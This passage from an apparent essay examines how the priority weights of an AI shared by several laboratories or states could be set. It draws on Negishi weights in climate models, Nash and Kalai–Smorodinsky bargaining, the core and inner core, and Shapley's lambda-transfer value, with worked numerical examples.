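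Stanton quotes modellers on their reasons for using these weights. Klaus Keller and colleagues conceded that large flows of capital to poor regions would greatly improve welfare, but feared that climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Alan Manne described the weights as each region's "dollar voting rights" over the world's resources.

This defence treats climate policy and redistribution as separate jobs. Governments can choose climate policy as though a dollar mattered equally everywhere, and help poor countries by other means. A theorem of welfare economics seems to support this defence, since any efficient outcome can arise from a market if governments first transfer enough wealth. But Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, points out that the efficient amount of emission cuts depends on who is rich, because richer people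 will pay more to avoid climate damage. If the transfers took place, the policy that was optimal in the model without them would no longer be efficient.

A related argument is that a policy is efficient if the winners *could* compensate the losers, whether or not they do. *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy* (Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters, 2026) counters this with a dilemma from Amartya Sen. The argument is unnecessary if the winners do pay, because everyone then gains. If they don't, the policy harms some people to benefit others, which Sen finds unacceptable.

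Economists have nevertheless moved away from giving extra weight to the poor. Zito Guerriero and colleagues examined 515 studies that estimate the damage from an additional ton of carbon dioxide. Almost 40 percent of those from 2000 to 2005 counted a dollar of damage more heavily if it fell on poor people, but fewer than 5 percent of those from 2020 to 2025 did.

Stanton's objection depends on comparing people's utilities. RICE assumes that everybody has the same utility function, so its weights indicate whose welfare counts for more. Two states sharing an AI might reject that comparison, and then a low weight for one of them would not in itself imply that its welfare counts for less. The poorer state could still complain that the outcome leaves it poor. The argument for keeping the AI out of redistribution is most persuasive when the principals have another way of making transfers and use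 it.

### Carbon prices under different weights

Lang ran a twelve-region version of RICE with Negishi weights and with equal weights for all people, allowing no transfers between regions. With equal weights, he first required one carbon price for the whole world and then let the price vary by region. Prices are in 2022 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide, and the model discounts future welfare by 1.5 percent a year.

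| Weights | Carbon price in 2025 | Peak warming | Industrial emissions, 2005–2595 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi | $25 everywhere | 3.00°C | (baseline) |
| Equal, one world price | $29 everywhere | 2.93°C | about 5% lower |
| Equal, regional prices | $5 in Africa to $338 in the United States | 2.60°C | about 21% lower |

Negishi weights make a dollar count the same everywhere, so the planner cuts emissions wherever that costs least, and every region has the same emissions price. With equal weights, a dollar spent on cutting emissions reduces welfare more in Africa than in the United States, so the planner puts most of the burden on rich regions if prices can vary between regions. The price is then $199 in the European Union, $32 in China and $10 in India.

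A person in the United States has a Negishi weight about 70 times that of a person in Africa. The American carbon price in the last row is also about 70 times the African one, because both ratios reflect how much more a dollar is worth to someone in Africa. With the model's utility function, a ratio of 70 corresponds to consumption per head about 17 times as high in the United States as in Africa.

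When the whole world has a single carbon price, equal weights and Negishi weights produce different prices almost entirely because of Africa, which suffers the most damage relative to the size of its economy and has the fastest-growing population. When Lang gave Africa a weight of zero and every other region equal weights, carbon prices were nearly the same as with Negishi weights.

Lang also calculated the world price each region would choose for itself. Russia would choose $7, the United States $30 and Africa $64. Under some simplifying assumptions, the price with Negishi weights is the average of these preferred prices weighted by each region's wealth, which Lang calls "one dollar, one vote". The price with equal weights is roughly the average weighted by population, or "one person, one vote".

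If every region must have the same price, the choice of weights affects that price much less than the discount rate does. Changing the weights raises the price from $25 to $29, while cutting the discount rate from 1.5 to 0.1 percent raises the Negishi price from $25 to $100. The weights matter more when the planner can decide who pays by setting regional prices. Regional prices make the rich regions worse off overall, although after 2150 every region consumes more than it would with Negishi weights.

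Transfers also have a large effect. In his 2024 draft, Lang found that if rich countries paid $100 billion a year for emission cuts in developing countries, the best single price with equal weights would rise from $29 to $54. With Negishi weights, such payments bring no gain in the model. These figures all come from one model, which leaves out uncertainty and inequality within regions, so the direction of the differences is more reliable than their size.

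### Who owns the atmosphere

Both sides of this dispute assume there is a market outcome for the weights to reproduce. In *Coase Meets Negishi*, Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026) argue that climate change has no single market outcome, because the outcome depends on who has which rights. If countries have a right to pollute, those that would benefit from a stable climate have to pay the polluters to stop. If countries have a right to be free of pollution, the polluters have to pay for the damage. Both arrangements can be efficient, but they lead to different weights, which the paper calls "beneficiary pays" and "polluter pays" weights.

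In the usual models, each region pays for its own emission cuts and bears its own damage. The three economists regard this as an unstated mixture of the two kinds of rights. Negishi weights separate climate policy from existing inequality, but climate change also redistributes wealth, and using these weights can't be a neutral way to treat that redistribution. The other two sets of weights involve international payments, which correspond to two items that governments already negotiate: money for emission cuts in poorer countries and "loss and damage" payments for harm from climate change.

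The same thing can happen with the two laboratories. Suppose B's electricity comes from a river on the border between them, and a court rules that half of the river belongs to A. The ruling doesn't change anyone's preferences or the amounts of chips and electricity, but it raises A's Negishi weight from 1/3 to 5/7, and the AI now gives A five sixths of the chips and five eighths of the electricity. The principals of a shared AI would similarly have to settle who owns anything that has no owner when they sign, including inventions the AI has yet to make.

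## What weights do the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions imply?

Negishi weights depend on what each principal owns. Two laboratories that plan to share an AI may have little to trade, but either can refuse to sign. Bargaining theory starts from this power to refuse. It describes a negotiation by the set of utility pairs the principals can reach together and the disagreement point (d₁, d₂), which gives their utilities if they fail to agree. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one attainable pair for each negotiation. If that pair lies on the frontier, the supporting line through it gives the weights.

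The laboratories' frontier is again the quarter circle a² + b² = 1. Suppose A could build a system of its own worth 0.6 to A, and B could build nothing useful. The disagreement point is then (0.6, 0).

### Nash's product rule

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's tastes. His solution is the attainable pair that maximizes the product of their gains over disagreement,

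(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

Nash derived the product from four axioms. The solution must be Pareto optimal. If the two positions are symmetric, both people must get the same utility. Changing the units of either person's utility must not change the deal. Finally, the agreement must stand if other options are removed, a condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

Nash's proof also yields the weights. Choose each principal's units so that disagreement is worth 0 and the Nash solution is worth 1. No attainable pair can then add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that pair, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have a product greater than 1, and (1, 1) would not be the maximum. So in these units the Nash solution maximizes the plain sum of utilities. The change of units divided each principal's gain by uᵢ − dᵢ, its gain at the solution, so in the original units the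 weights are proportional to

1/(uᵢ − dᵢ).

(The axioms complete the proof. The triangle of all pairs that add up to at most 2 is symmetric, so its solution is (1, 1), and cutting the triangle down to the real options removes nothing that anyone chose.)

The Nash solution implies a larger weight for the principal that gains less, so that the weighted gains are equal. *The Nash Bargaining Solution* (Rachmilevitch, 2023) credits Lloyd Shapley with proving in 1969 that Nash's is the only solution that does not depend on the units of utility and that, for some rescaling of utilities, both maximizes their total and equalizes gains.

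On the quarter circle, the weights that select a point (a, b) are in the ratio a : b. Nash's weights are in the ratio b : (a − 0.6), so the solution satisfies

a(a − 0.6) = b².

Substituting 1 − a² for b² gives 2a² − 0.6a − 1 = 0, so a is about 0.873 and b about 0.488. The gains are 0.273 for A and 0.488 for B. Scaling their inverses to add up to one gives weights of 0.641 for A and 0.359 for B. An AI with these weights gives A 76 percent of its time. If A doubles all its utility numbers, its gain becomes 0.546 and its weight falls to 0.472, but A still gets 76 percent.

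Nash's example was a barter between Bill, who has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack, who has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. In the deal with the largest product of gains, Bill gives Jack everything but the box and receives everything but the hat. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. Their weights are inversely proportional to these gains, so Bill's is 5/17 and Jack's is 12/17. An AI with these weights could reach the same deal by giving each object to the person with the higher weighted utility for it. The pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so it goes to Bill because 5 × 10 is more than 12 × 1. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, but it goes to Jack because 5 × 2 is less than 12 × 1.

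Nash meant his solution as a prediction of what rational bargainers would do. As some support for that reading, Kıbrıs (2008) describes in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* how two people who take turns making offers will settle close to the Nash solution if both are very patient. One can also read a bargaining solution as advice from an arbitrator.

If the principals differ in bargaining power, one can drop the symmetry axiom and raise each gain to a power pᵢ before multiplying. The weights are then proportional to pᵢ/(uᵢ − dᵢ). With a disagreement point of (0, 0) and powers of 0.6 and 0.4, laboratory A gets 60 percent of the time but has a priority weight of 0.55.

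### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept Nash's first three axioms and replaced the fourth. Their solution is the efficient point at which each principal gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain, which is the most it could gain if the other received only its disagreement utility.

A could get at most 1, a gain of 0.4. If A gets only 0.6, B can have 0.8, which is a gain of 0.8. The two fractions are equal when

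(a − 0.6)/0.4 = b/0.8,

or b = 2(a − 0.6). This is a straight line from the disagreement point toward (1, 0.8), and it crosses the quarter circle where 5a² − 4.8a + 0.44 = 0. So a is about 0.857 and b about 0.515, and each laboratory gets 64 percent of its largest possible gain.

The rule contains no weights, so we infer them from the slope of the frontier. At (0.857, 0.515), the ratio a : b gives weights of 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B. If A doubles its utility numbers, its weight falls to 0.454, but its share of the time stays at 74 percent.

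In place of the independence axiom, Kalai and Smorodinsky require *monotonicity*. If new options let B get at least as much as before for every utility level A might demand, and A's best attainable utility stays the same, B must not end up worse off. Demuynck (2026), in *Bargaining Solutions*, proves that only one rule satisfies this axiom and the other three. If the utilities are rescaled so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and each principal's best is 1, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is some pair (k, k). A smaller problem that offers only lotteries over (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (k, k) is symmetric, so its solution must be (k, k). By monotonicity, restoring the other options can't lower either principal's utility. Since (k, k) is efficient in the full problem, it must be the solution there too.

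### What an outside option buys

If neither laboratory could build anything alone, the disagreement point would be (0, 0), and both rules would give the laboratories equal weights and split the time evenly. A's advantage in the example comes entirely from the system it could build by itself. The better that system would be, the more weight A gets, even though nobody ever builds it. In each row below, B's alternative is worth nothing.

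| Worth of A's own system | Nash: A's weight | Nash: A's share of time | Kalai–Smorodinsky: A's weight | Kalai–Smorodinsky: A's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 50% | 0.500 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.560 | 62% | 0.546 | 59% |
| 0.6 | 0.641 | 76% | 0.625 | 74% |
| 0.8 | 0.725 | 87% | 0.710 | 86% |

A therefore has a reason to exaggerate the value of its own system. If that system would be worth 0.6 to A but A persuades B that it would be worth 0.8, Nash's rule raises A's weight from 0.641 to 0.725. B's utility drops from 0.488 to 0.355, but B would still rather sign than get nothing. Critch lists this incentive among the problems that a workable system for negotiating over an AI would have to solve.

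A can also gain by making B's alternative worse. Suppose each laboratory could build a system worth 0.5 on its own, so that they would split the time evenly. A now threatens to hire away B's engineers, which would reduce the value of B's system to 0.2 and leave A's at 0.5. The Nash solution moves to (0.8, 0.6), which raises A's weight to 4/7 and gives it 64 percent of the time without its having to carry out the threat. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give A about the same weight, 0.57.

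Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his theory to cover threats like this. Preparing a threat can also use up resources. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models parties who invest in "guns", which improve their position if talks fail but leave less to share if talks succeed. For two states, the "guns" could be rival AI programmes. If the states agreed to set the weights by Nash's rule next year, both would have a reason to race until then, which the shared AI was supposed to prevent. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor looks for rules that depend less on threats, but regards the problem as open.

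A principal can also gain by misreporting its attitude to risk. Kıbrıs explains that under both rules a principal does better when its opponent is more risk-averse, so each has an incentive to appear less risk-averse than it is. If the disagreement point is (0, 0) and A claims that its utility is x instead of √x, Nash's rule gives A two thirds of the time instead of half. If B does the same, the split is even again.

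An outside option doesn't always give a party more weight. Suppose the two firms that care only about money have 100 to divide, and one of them could earn 20 alone. Both rules divide the surplus of 80 equally, so the firms get 60 and 40, but their weights stay equal, as they were without the outside option. The option changes only the division they write into their agreement. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* notes more generally that the two rules agree whenever the frontier is flat.

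Critch points out a related danger that if weights select a whole edge of the frontier, part of that edge may be worse for someone than no deal. In the cake example, suppose that without the robot Bob could get 24 and Alice nothing. The Nash solution is then 6 for Alice and 27 for Bob, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3. Splitting the cake scores equally well under these weights, so a robot that has only the weights may split it, which gives Bob 20, less than he could get without the robot. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly so that the frontier curves and the tie disappears.

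### When the set of options changes

Kalai and Smorodinsky objected that Nash's rule can leave someone worse off when the options available to them improve. The blog post *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems (2015)* gives their example. Two principals, A and B, can have utilities (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) or any lottery among these, and get nothing if they disagree. Nash's rule selects (0.75, 0.75). If (1, 0.7) also becomes available, then for any utility A gets, B can get at least as much as before, and usually more. But Nash's rule switches to (1, 0.7), so B's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead raises both utilities to about 0.77.

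In this example, B's Nash weight rises from 0.5 to 0.59 while its utility falls, so a negotiator who looked only at the weights would wrongly conclude that B had gained. The failure of monotonicity could also give laboratories a reason to hide discoveries. If B's researchers had found the technique that made (1, 0.7) possible, B would have done better to keep it secret.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has the opposite fault, because options that nobody chose can affect the result. In the quarter-circle example with a disagreement point of (0, 0), both rules split the AI's time evenly. If B then finds that its equipment can use at most 64 percent of the AI's time, its best possible utility falls from 1 to 0.8. An even split is still available, and Nash's rule keeps it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule increases A's share to 61 percent and A's weight to 5/9, because B's best possible utility has fallen.

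Nash defended his axiom by imagining that the bargainers agree in advance to ignore some of their options. If the deal they already consider fair is still available, they have no reason to change it. But the argument is less persuasive when B's bargaining position depended on the lost options. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives (2025)* proposes a compromise that applies the axiom only when the players' maximum utilities stay the same. B's limit on usable time could then change the deal, because it lowers B's maximum utility.

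I doubt two laboratories would settle this by argument. B would prefer Nash's rule after the equipment problem and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule after the new technique, so they should choose the rule before they know how their options will change.

### Three or more principals

Nash's rule extends easily to larger groups. It still maximizes the product of everyone's gains, and the weights are still proportional to 1/(uᵢ − dᵢ). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not extend so well. Roth (1979), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, proved that with three or more players no rule can be Pareto optimal, symmetric and monotone, even if monotonicity applies only when everyone's best attainable utility is unchanged.

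In a three-person version of Roth's counterexample, laboratories A, B and C can choose utilities of (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), disagreement at (0, 0, 0), or any lottery among these. Each could get at most 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires all three to have equal utility. But C always gets as much as A and B combined, so the three can be equal only at zero. The rule therefore selects disagreement, although an even lottery between the first two options would give them (0.5, 0.5, 1).

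If C could throw utility away, the rule would select (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). C would still get only half of what it could have without taking anything from A or B, and the only weights that fit the outcome are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and zero for C. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) changes the rule so that the other principals can keep gaining once the worst-off can gain no more, which takes C up to 1. The changed rule satisfies only a weaker form of monotonicity. Nash's rule selects (0.5, 0.5, 1) directly, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

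With three or more principals, two could also threaten to leave together, and individual disagreement points don't capture that threat. *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) keeps Nash's product but treats what a coalition could get as a limit on acceptable outcomes, rather than subtracting it from anyone's payoff. Shapley's extension of the theory to many players instead starts from what each principal contributes to every group.

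### Why the weights come last

Under both rules, the weights can be calculated only once the solution is known. The Nash weights depend on the gains uᵢ − dᵢ at the solution, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky weights depend on the slope of the frontier there. Principals who want to follow either rule therefore can't agree on weights such as 0.6 and 0.4 before they list the AI's options.

No single pair of weights can reproduce either solution for every set of options. An AI with fixed weights has a single, consistent ranking of lotteries, and Peitler (2023) finds in *Rational Bargaining* that neither solution always selects what an agent with such a ranking would prefer. B's deadline weeks show why. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the laboratories apply Nash's rule separately each week. In an ordinary week they split the time evenly, which implies equal weights. In a deadline week B's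 utility is 2√(1 − x), but the rule ignores the factor of 2, so they split the time evenly again, and A's implied weight rises to 2/3. Over the two weeks A gets a total utility of 1.41 and B gets 2.12.

Now suppose they bargain once, over a policy for both weeks. Nash's rule gives A a weight of about 0.60, which the AI uses in both weeks. A gets 69 percent of the ordinary week and 36 percent of the deadline week. A's utility rises to 1.43 and B's to 2.15. Both gain because weekly bargaining had set a different exchange rate between their utilities each week, so they could still benefit from a trade across weeks.

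So the laboratories should list everything the AI might do, apply the rule once to the whole set of policies, and then keep the weights it produces. The list will be incomplete, and if the AI later becomes able to do something nobody foresaw, reapplying the rule would usually produce different weights. The old weights still select efficient policies from the larger set, provided the laboratories agree about the facts. But those policies may no longer divide the gains as the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would, and one laboratory may get less than it could now get alone.

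## Which weights keep every group of principals from leaving?

An agreement that gives each laboratory more than it could get alone can still fail if two of them would do better together. Suppose laboratories A, B and C share an AI, and a share x of its time is worth √x to the laboratory that gets it. With equal weights, each gets a third of the time, worth 0.577. No laboratory could build a system alone, and neither could C with just one partner, but A and B could pool their staff and build one with 80 percent of the shared AI's capacity. If they split that evenly, each would have the equivalent of 40 percent of the shared AI, worth 0.632, so both would leave.

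The equal-weights policy is still Pareto optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal when no change would help someone without hurting anyone else, and A and B's departure would hurt C. Nash's product rule doesn't prevent the departure either. If all three get nothing when they disagree, the rule also gives each of them a third, because it doesn't depend on what any two of them could get on their own.

### The core

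V(S) is the set of utility combinations that a group S of principals could achieve by itself. An outcome is in the *core* if the principals can achieve it together and no group S has an option in V(S) that gives all its members more utility. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, counts the core and the Shapley value, discussed below, among the most central ideas in the theory of cooperation.

The definition needs the whole set V(S) because principals can't transfer utility to one another the way they can transfer money. A can give B some computing time, but the time may be worth less to B than it was to A. If the principals cared only about money, a single number, the most the group could earn, would be enough to describe each group, because its members could divide that sum as they liked.

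To keep A and B from leaving together, the AI has to give them at least 80 percent of its time in total. With these utility functions, a laboratory's weight is proportional to the square root of its share. So if A and B have equal weights, C's weight can be at most 0.261, with 0.369 each for A and B. The core limits the weights but does not determine them. Even a division of 79 percent for A, 1 percent for B and 20 percent for C is in the core, since A and B could not both improve on it by leaving.

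Some games have no core outcome, so no weights can keep every group from leaving. For example, if any two of the three laboratories could build a system with more than two thirds of the shared AI's capacity, each pair would demand more than two thirds of the shared AI's time. These demands would add up to more than twice the available time. They can't all be met, because each laboratory belongs to two pairs and the pairs' shares therefore add up to exactly twice the available time. Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley found a general version of this test for transferable payoffs in the 1960s, and lecture notes by the economist Mihai Manea contain a proof.

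### The inner core

A stricter test uses the AI's weights directly. An outcome u is in the *inner core* if there are positive weights λ₁, λ₂, … such that, for every group S and every option u′ in V(S),

Σ λᵢu′ᵢ ≤ Σ λᵢuᵢ,

where both sums run over the members of S. That is, no group could reach a higher weighted total alone than it gets under the agreement. When S includes everyone, the inequality means that u maximizes the weighted sum, so an AI with these weights could choose it. And if a group could leave and make all of its members better off, its weighted total would rise, so every inner-core outcome is also in the core. The weights have to be positive because a zero weight would hide a principal's own reason to leave.

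In the example with A and B's joint system, the two tests allow the same divisions of time, provided everyone gets some. They can differ when a group's options suit one member much better than another. Suppose each pair has only one plan for leaving. A and B's plan gives A 0.8 and B 0.5, B and C's gives B 0.8 and C 0.5, and C and A's gives C 0.8 and A 0.5. An even split of the shared AI, worth 0.577 to each, is in the core because every plan would make one partner worse off. But only equal weights select the even split, and at equal weights each pair's plan totals 1.3, compared with 1.15 under the even split, so the even split is not in the inner core.

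The inner core treats a group's members as if they could transfer weighted utility to each other, so that A could compensate B for leaving. *Fictitious-Transfers in Cooperative Game Theory* (Myerson, 1990) reviews the history of this device. The members can't actually make such transfers, but a lottery could sometimes have the same effect. Suppose a go-between draws one of the three pairs at random and invites both members to leave, without telling them which pair it is. An invited laboratory has an even chance of getting 0.8 or 0.5, which averages 0.65, so it accepts. No such lottery can break up an inner-core outcome, because it would have to raise the groups' weighted totals on average, and no group's total can rise.

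Laboratories would probably find it hard to organize a secret lottery, so the core is the more realistic requirement for a treaty. Qin (1993) also points out in *A Conjecture of Shapley and Shubik on Competitive Outcomes in the Cores* that the inner core is sometimes empty when the core is not. The inner core's advantage is that engineers can check it by comparing two numbers for each group.

### Why market outcomes pass the test

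Negishi weights, the inverses of the traders' marginal utilities of income, always pass the inner-core test if utilities are concave and a group that leaves has only its own possessions to live on. The proof takes a few lines. Let eᵢ be trader i's possessions, xᵢ the bundle it has in equilibrium, and p·y the cost of a bundle y at the equilibrium prices. At the margin, another unit of spending adds at most μᵢ to the trader's utility. Since utility is concave, further spending never adds more than that, so for any other bundle yᵢ,

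Uᵢ(yᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(xᵢ) + μᵢ(p·yᵢ − p·xᵢ).

Trader i spends its whole income, so p·xᵢ = p·eᵢ. Multiplying by the Negishi weight wᵢ = 1/μᵢ then gives

wᵢUᵢ(yᵢ) ≤ wᵢUᵢ(xᵢ) + p·yᵢ − p·eᵢ.

Now suppose a group leaves and divides its own possessions among its members. The new bundles yᵢ add up to the possessions eᵢ, so they cost the same in total. When we add the inequality over the group, the price terms cancel:

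Σ wᵢUᵢ(yᵢ) ≤ Σ wᵢUᵢ(xᵢ).

Suppose a third laboratory, C, joins the two that traded chips for electricity, and that C owns half of the chips and has the same utility function as A. The Negishi weights are then 1/6 each for A and C and 2/3 for B. Under the agreement, A and B have a weighted total of −0.548 (the numbers are negative because they are logarithms of shares below one). If A and B left with half the chips and all of the electricity, their highest possible weighted total would be −0.572.

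The proof assumes that what a group can achieve depends only on what it owns. That is reasonable for chips and electricity, but less so for an arms race. If A and B left to build their own AI, C might respond by racing them or sabotaging their work, and V(S) would then depend on C's expected reaction. Climate treaties have a similar problem, since countries that leave still suffer from everyone else's emissions.

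Conversely, Shapley and Shubik (1975), in *Competitive Outcomes in the Cores of Market Games*, started from any game that arises from trade with money, so that utility is transferable, and constructed a market whose competitive outcomes fill the entire core. They also showed that, for any single core outcome, some market gives every group the same possibilities as the game does and has that outcome as its only competitive one. They conjectured that both results hold for the inner core when there is no money, and Qin proved this.

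Qin's first result uses an artificial market in which the priority weights are prices. Each principal owns one unit of its own participation and wants only one good, its own utility. A firm that hires the members of a group S can produce any utility combination u′ in V(S). Let the price of principal i's utility be λᵢ, and let the principal's wage be λᵢuᵢ, which is just enough to buy uᵢ. The firm then pays Σ λᵢuᵢ in wages and sells its output for Σ λᵢu′ᵢ. The inner-core inequality means no firm can make a profit, so the market is in equilibrium.

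Any inner-core outcome is therefore the equilibrium of some market, and its supporting weights are that market's Negishi weights. But markets with different equilibria can give every group the same possibilities, so what each group could do alone doesn't determine the weights. The principals also have to know who owns what, or choose among the remaining weights by some other rule.

### Paying principals for what they contribute

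One such rule rewards each principal for what it adds to the others. When payoffs are in money, a participant's *Shapley value* is the amount by which its arrival raises what the group can earn, averaged over all the orders in which the participants could arrive one at a time.

Adding up utilities like this requires an exchange rate between them, which the priority weights provide. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, observed that negotiators compare utilities both to find the most efficient outcome and to share the gains equitably. He accepted an outcome only if a single set of weights makes it both efficient and equitable. Such an outcome is called a *lambda-transfer value*, and the principals could look for one as follows.

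1. Propose a weight λᵢ for each principal.
2. For each group S, calculate v(S), the highest weighted total the group could reach alone.
3. Calculate each principal's Shapley value φᵢ from these totals.
4. Divide φᵢ by λᵢ to turn it back into utility, and check whether the AI can give every principal this much at once. If it can, stop. If not, raise the weights of the principals who get less than φᵢ in weighted utility from the AI's best policy, lower the weights of those who get more, and go back to step 2.

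In the earlier example of three laboratories, A and B could build a system with 80 percent of the shared AI's capacity. If every weight starts at 1, the highest weighted total is 1.732 for all three together, 1.265 for A and B, and zero for every other group. C adds to the total only when it joins last, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is (1.732 − 1.265)/3, or 0.156. A and B have Shapley values of 0.788 each. The AI can't deliver these utilities because they would take 127 percent of its time. Its best policy at equal weights gives each laboratory 0.577, which is more than C's Shapley value and less than A's and B's, so C's weight has to fall.

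The adjustment ends with weights of about 0.436 each for A and B and 0.128 for C. The AI then gives A and B 48 percent of its time each and C 4 percent. A and B each get a utility of 0.692, more than the 0.632 they could get by leaving, so in this case the lambda-transfer value is in the core.

Shapley used a fixed-point theorem to prove that suitable weights exist under general conditions, as long as some weights are allowed to be zero. Like Negishi's proof, his doesn't guarantee that adjusting the weights step by step will find them.

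With two principals, the lambda-transfer value is the Nash solution. If they disagree, principal 1 has a weighted utility of λ₁d₁ and principal 2 has λ₂d₂. Each arrives first half the time, so the Shapley value gives each its own disagreement amount plus half of whatever they gain by cooperating. Their weighted gains are therefore equal:

λ₁(u₁ − d₁) = λ₂(u₂ − d₂).

An efficient outcome with equal weighted gains is exactly what Nash's rule selects.

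### Roth's game

With three principals, the lambda-transfer value can give some of them reason to leave. The economist Alvin Roth showed this with a game in *Values for Games without Sidepayments* (1980). Principals 1 and 2 together can get utilities of (½, ½, 0), listed in order from principal 1 to principal 3. Principals 1 and 3 can get (p, 0, 1 − p), and principals 2 and 3 can get (0, p, 1 − p), where p is less than ½. Anyone acting alone gets nothing, and all three together can choose any lottery over the pairs' options.

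Principals 1 and 2 would each rather work with the other than with 3, and they don't need 3's permission. Together they can each get ½, the most either could get from any option in the game. The only efficient outcome in the core is therefore (½, ½, 0).

The lambda-transfer value gives a different result, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). With equal weights, each pair has a total of 1, and so do all three principals together. These totals are symmetric, so the Shapley value is ⅓ for everyone. The AI can deliver these payoffs, as the procedure requires. If p is ¼, for example, it uses the option of 1 and 2 with probability 5/9 and each of the other two pairs' options with probability 2/9. However, 1 and 2 would both gain by leaving together.

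The fault comes from averaging over orders of arrival. In some orders, principal 1 meets principal 3 before principal 2, and the pair produces a weighted total of 1, the same as principals 1 and 2 would produce. Principal 3 gets credit for this partnership even though principal 1 would never choose principal 3 over principal 2.

If the AI gives principal 3 less weight than both 1 and 2, it selects (½, ½, 0). Even a slight reduction is enough, because all three options tie under equal weights. The inner core requires a larger reduction. If 1 and 2 each have a weight of 1 and 3 has a weight of t, then 1 and 3 could reach a weighted total of p + t(1 − p) on their own. The agreement gives them a total of ½, all of which goes to principal 1. So t can be at most (½ − p)/(1 − p), which is ⅓ when p is ¼.

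### The dispute over the value

Roth concluded that results like this one are hard to reconcile with rational play. In the same year, the economist Wayne Shafer published an example involving trade. *Non-Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations* (Scafuri and Yannelis, 1984) restates and extends it. In one version, trader 1 owns a unit of one good, trader 2 owns a unit of another, and trader 0 owns nothing. All three get the same utility from equal amounts of the two goods, but trader 0 gets more than the others from unequal amounts. For example, a unit of one good without the other is worth ½ to trader 0 and ¼ to trader 1 or 2.

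At equal weights, trader 0 therefore adds ¼ when it arrives second and nothing when it arrives first or last. It arrives second in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/12, and the procedure gives it a twelfth of each good. Traders 1 and 2 get a utility of 11/24 each, although they could have had ½ each by trading only with each other.

The game theorist Robert Aumann defended the value. In *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1983), he proved that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms. Some come from Nash, including independence from the units of utility and from irrelevant alternatives. Under another, an outcome that is a reasonable compromise in each of two games should also be reasonable before a coin toss chooses between them, unless the principals can use the uncertainty to their common advantage. The theorem doesn't cover Roth's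 game, because it requires a frontier without corners. But if the corners were rounded off slightly, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) would still be a value, and principals 1 and 2 would still want to leave.

Aumann described the value as a group decision or an arbitrator's award that is reasonable in view of everyone's alternatives, in contrast to outcomes that are stable in themselves, such as those in the core. On this reading, Roth's game doesn't refute the value, because the value isn't meant to keep 1 and 2 from leaving. But the game does limit when principals can use the value to set an AI's weights. They could adopt it if they had already bound themselves to accept an arbitrator's decision. If 1 and 2 can still sign a contract with each other, they will do that instead of accepting the award.

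The equal outcome is also easier to defend as a forecast when p is close to ½. If p is 0.49, principal 1 loses very little by accepting an offer from principal 3, and risks getting nothing if it refuses and principal 3 pairs with principal 2. Principal 2 is in the same position, so any pair might form. But the value is still (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) when p is 0.01. Principal 1 would then give up almost everything by accepting principal 3's offer, to avoid a risk that one conversation with principal 2 could remove.

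Aumann (1985) answered both examples in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*. Roth (1986) replied and Aumann (1986) wrote a rejoinder, both under the same title. Sergiu Hart, in his survey *Advances in Value Theory* (1990), places the truth somewhere between their positions.

Scafuri and Yannelis raised a different objection, to the weights themselves. They added a fourth trader to Shafer's example, identical to trader 0 but with a lower weight. If that weight is 0.4, a unit of one good adds only 0.2 to the weighted total when the fourth trader holds it, compared with 0.25 when trader 1 or 2 does. The fourth trader therefore contributes nothing to any group and receives nothing, while trader 0 still gets a twelfth of each good. The fourth trader's contribution is zero only because its weight is low, so the procedure can confirm a bias already in the proposed weights. Scafuri and Yannelis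 took this as a reason to doubt that the weights are meaningful comparisons of utility.

Swapping the twins' weights gives another lambda-transfer value, in which the fourth trader gets the twelfth. Aumann was not troubled by games with several values. He compared them to cases in which two laws apply and give contradictory results, so a judge has to choose. Two states with identical interests and resources would probably be more concerned about which of them received the lower weight.

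Harsanyi (1980), in *Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games without Side Payments"*, replied that cooperative solutions in general tend to have difficulties like those in Roth's game, and recommended modelling the bargaining itself as a noncooperative game. Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, applied an older solution of Harsanyi's to Roth's and Shafer's examples and found that the difficulties "disappear".

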